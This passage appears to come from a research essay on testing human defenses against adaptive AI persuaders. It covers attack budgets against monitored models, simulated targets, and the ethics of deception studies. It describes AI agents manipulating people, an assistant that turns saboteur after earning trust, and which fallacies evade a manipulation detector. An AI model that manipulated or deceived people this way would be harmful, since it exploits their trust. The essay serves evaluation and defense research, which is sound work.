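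The two searches and the confirmation experiment together need 8,000 participants. If each spends half an hour and earns $12 an hour, the rate in several of these studies, they cost $48,000. That is a lot for a university laboratory, but the largest study of AI political persuasion had far more participants.

### Success against budget

Testers should report how much effort the attacker made as well as how often it succeeded. *IH-Challenge* (2026) does this for a test in which 127 people attacked versions of the language model GPT-5-Mini and refined their attacks as they went.

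| Version | Average attempts per task | Tasks with a successful attack | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| With added training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| With added training and an output monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The attackers tried harder against the trained model but succeeded less often. The share of tasks with a successful attack fell by about two-thirds, and success per attempt fell by almost three-quarters.

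Carlini and colleagues want a curve showing how attack success rises as the limit on changes to the image grows. The natural counterpart for a human defense would plot attack success against the size of the search. The next table shows what that curve might look like in the invented design if the strategies' true success rates vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points.

| Strategies tried | Graduates used in the search | Winner's apparent success | Winner's true success |
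|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 250 | 41% | 35% |
| 10 | 500 | 44% | 37% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 47% | 39% |
| 40 | 2,000 | 50% | 40% |

Half of the apparent gain comes from luck. The true rate also rises more slowly as the search grows. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the length of an attack to see whether it still improves, but here going from 20 strategies to 40 adds only about one point, which a study with 400 people per condition couldn't detect. Even if the rate stopped rising, that would show only that trying more strategies of the same kinds no longer helped. A different idea might do much better, as happened when people attacking image models replaced a broken search method.

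### Signs that the persuader is too weak

A persuader can fail because the defense is good or because the persuader is bad. The checks below adapt the warning signs from image research to people. They are inferences from that research and the guidelines, and nobody has validated them in human studies.

| What should happen | A likely problem if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| A persuader that knows about the course does at least as well as one that doesn't | It avoids techniques that still work, or makes people suspicious by alluding to the course |
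| A persuader that can converse does at least as well as the best fixed message | It adds replies that weaken its case, when it could have sent the message and stopped |
| A larger search doesn't produce a worse persuader | The search is selecting lucky strategies |
| A tuned persuader beats strategies picked at random | The search is rewarding the wrong outcome |
| The persuader succeeds on people without the course | It is weak against everyone, or the scenario is unconvincing |
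| The persuader succeeds on people who took a deliberately useless course | Taking any course makes people suspicious of the adviser |
| Nearly everyone chooses the worse fund if the persuader may rewrite all the evidence | People aren't reading the evidence or taking the choice seriously |

The idea for the useless course comes from Carlini and colleagues' advice to try any new attack on a defense already known to be broken. An attack that can't beat that defense is no use for judging a better one.

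Chance can also make a check fail. With 400 people per condition, two equally good persuaders will differ by more than 6.6 points in about one comparison in twenty. A failed check is a reason to read the conversations and improve the persuader, but it doesn't by itself invalidate the study.

### Can simulated people take part in the search?

Each search in the invented design would cost $12,000 in participants' pay. Wachowiak and colleagues also built COAX-Bench, a benchmark in which language models play the people an adversary tries to manipulate. They ran 16,212 simulated conversations and spent $1,050, including preliminary tests. At that price, a tester could try thousands of strategies on simulated graduates and then test only the best 40 on real ones, provided that simulated and real graduates respond to the same strategies.

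COAX-Bench suggests that simulated targets often don't respond as people do. Wachowiak and colleagues simulated the four decisions from their human experiment with the same adversary and warden. Without a warden, the simulated targets were somewhat harder to manipulate than people, though the rates were close in three of the four decisions. The difference was larger with a warden, because the simulated targets followed its advice much more closely than people did. The warden's effect was similar only in the investment decision. A simulation would therefore have exaggerated how well the warden protects people.

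No single model predicted people's decisions well, partly because each model made nearly the same choice every time. Averaging over several models helped. In the full benchmark, the adversary's success ranged from 24.5% to 50% depending on the target's assigned personality. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend COAX-Bench for comparing versions of a warden, but not for estimating how susceptible people are.

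Fan and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction. OpenAI had reported that an AI persuader got money from another AI in up to 57% of MakeMePay attempts, but in Fan and colleagues' version, only 32.4% of people without the tutorial paid. The two tests weren't identical, but their results and those from COAX-Bench suggest that no fixed correction can convert simulated success rates into human ones.

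A search can work with a simulation that gets the rates wrong, as long as it ranks strategies correctly. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that it will in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They compared five leading language models with a "naive" persuader that repeated one sentence saying the claim was true or false. Against an ordinary language model playing the target, the naive persuader ranked second of the six. When the target's instructions also included a map of related beliefs, the naive persuader ranked first. In one case, repetition moved the target's belief by 89 percentage points, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one.

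Moore and colleagues assumed, without testing it on people, that bare repetition doesn't persuade them. Still, repetition seems unlikely to persuade people better than every leading model's arguments do. A search on these simulated targets might therefore choose a persuader that just repeats itself. That persuader would probably fail on real graduates, so even a weak course would look strong. A bad simulation can mislead a tester much as obfuscated gradients can.

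Moore and colleagues also built a better simulated target, which keeps explicit probabilities for several related beliefs and updates them after each message. Against this target, the naive persuader came last. An AI judge rated the target's conversations and belief changes about as human-like as those of real participants (81 and 80 out of 100), while the ordinary simulation scored 65. However, the two simulations were almost equally accurate at predicting what individual people ended up believing, with average errors of 0.143 and 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1.

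More personal detail may not solve the problem. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that models had difficulty even when given a persona tailored to each participant and shown exactly what that person had seen. Training the stand-in on records of what people did is more promising. *Learning to Lie* (2025) tested two attackers on 25 human teams, whose AI assistant behaved honestly for 10 rounds and then tried to lower their scores for 15. The attacker that used a model learned from data did statistically significant damage ($p < .01$), while the effect of the attacker that used a psychological theory could have been chance ($p = .12$). This is weak evidence, with only 12 or 13 teams per attacker, but it agrees with the advertising research in which trial and error was more useful than theory.

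Testers can measure how far to trust a simulation by running the same 40 strategies on simulated and real graduates and comparing the rankings. With the spread assumed earlier, half of the variation in the human results is noise, so even a flawless simulation would show a correlation of only about 0.7 with those results.

Simulated people could also help researchers prepare the materials. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) generates groups of 50 simulated participants and examines their reasoning to check whether they interpret a study's questions as intended. A mistake at this stage does less harm, because real participants still provide the results.

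*Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) describes BRIES, a system with most of the parts of an adaptive test. One AI agent writes manipulative text, another detects the technique, and a third "inoculates" the text by rewriting it to remove its fallacies. But the experiments used an existing set of synthetic texts instead of the agent that writes the attacks, and they had no human participants. Automated tools measured qualities of the rewritten texts, such as emotional tone, so the results don't show whether anyone became harder to deceive. They do suggest that an attacker trying to evade the detector would use distractions and attacks on a person's reputation, which it often missed, rather than appeals to fear and authority, which it easily caught.

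### Deceiving people on purpose

An ethics committee can read the messages for an ordinary persuasion experiment in advance, but in an adaptive search the persuader writes new ones as it goes, and the researchers keep whichever deceive people most. The committee therefore has to approve limits on the search, such as a ban on threats. Real attackers won't observe those limits, so an ethical test will tend to underestimate the worst case.

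Fictional facts reduce the risk, because a false belief about an invented fund does not matter after the experiment. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) used fictional everyday situations, and Sabour and colleagues asked people to imagine themselves in hypothetical ones. Fan and colleagues told participants that no real money would leave their accounts. But people may be careless with imaginary money, and they have no background knowledge of an invented fund to help them resist. Researchers could offer a small real bonus for choosing the better fund, and afterwards also pay it to everyone the persuader fooled.

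Informed consent is difficult because a full explanation would put people on guard. The consent form for *The Hidden Puppet Master* mentioned persuasive language and said that some details would come later. Participants could stop at any time, and the researchers revealed the hidden incentives at the end. According to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), another version of Costello and colleagues' paper, participants in those experiments knew in advance that the information might be inaccurate. A general warning like this mildly protects everyone. It doesn't obviously bias the comparison between groups, but it may make the course look less useful than it would be to people with no warning.

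Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions. This was a sensible precaution, but it left out some of the people who might be easiest to manipulate, so a course that passes the test may not protect them.

Debriefing matters more as the persuader gets better. Sabour and colleagues explained the best choice in each scenario right afterwards. Costello and colleagues gave a correction to everyone who had heard their AI promote a conspiracy theory. In a test of a course, the debriefing could also explain the trick that worked, so that participants leave better prepared than they were after the course alone.

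Researchers should decide in advance when to drop a strategy and when to end the whole search. They might drop any strategy that several people find distressing, and end the search once a persuader does as well on people who took the course as on people who didn't. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) describes a way to check results continually without raising the risk of a false conclusion. The paper reanalyzed an experiment testing eight ways of reducing the spread of misinformation on 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria. The method could rule out two of the eight as the best option after about 1,000 people, but it took about 13,000 to rule out doing nothing as the best option. Stopping early can therefore spare many people from clearly inferior strategies, but it won't settle small differences quickly.

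After the experiment, the researchers have to decide what to publish. Carlini and colleagues want complete code and models released so that others can check the work. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined the 2018 conference defenses, rebuilding them took five times as long as testing them. But a persuader that has learned to defeat a popular course could also be used to deceive people who took it. Moore and colleagues raise the same concern about accurate simulations of people, which could help someone design better manipulation.

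Sabour and colleagues had to consider whether to share the instructions for their manipulative agents. Agents given elaborate strategies had been little more effective than agents given only a hidden objective, so keeping the instructions secret would have protected few people. The case for secrecy is stronger when a search has found a specific gap in a course that many people take. The researchers could give the course's designers time to close the gap, then publish the method and success rates and share the winning instructions with other testers on request.
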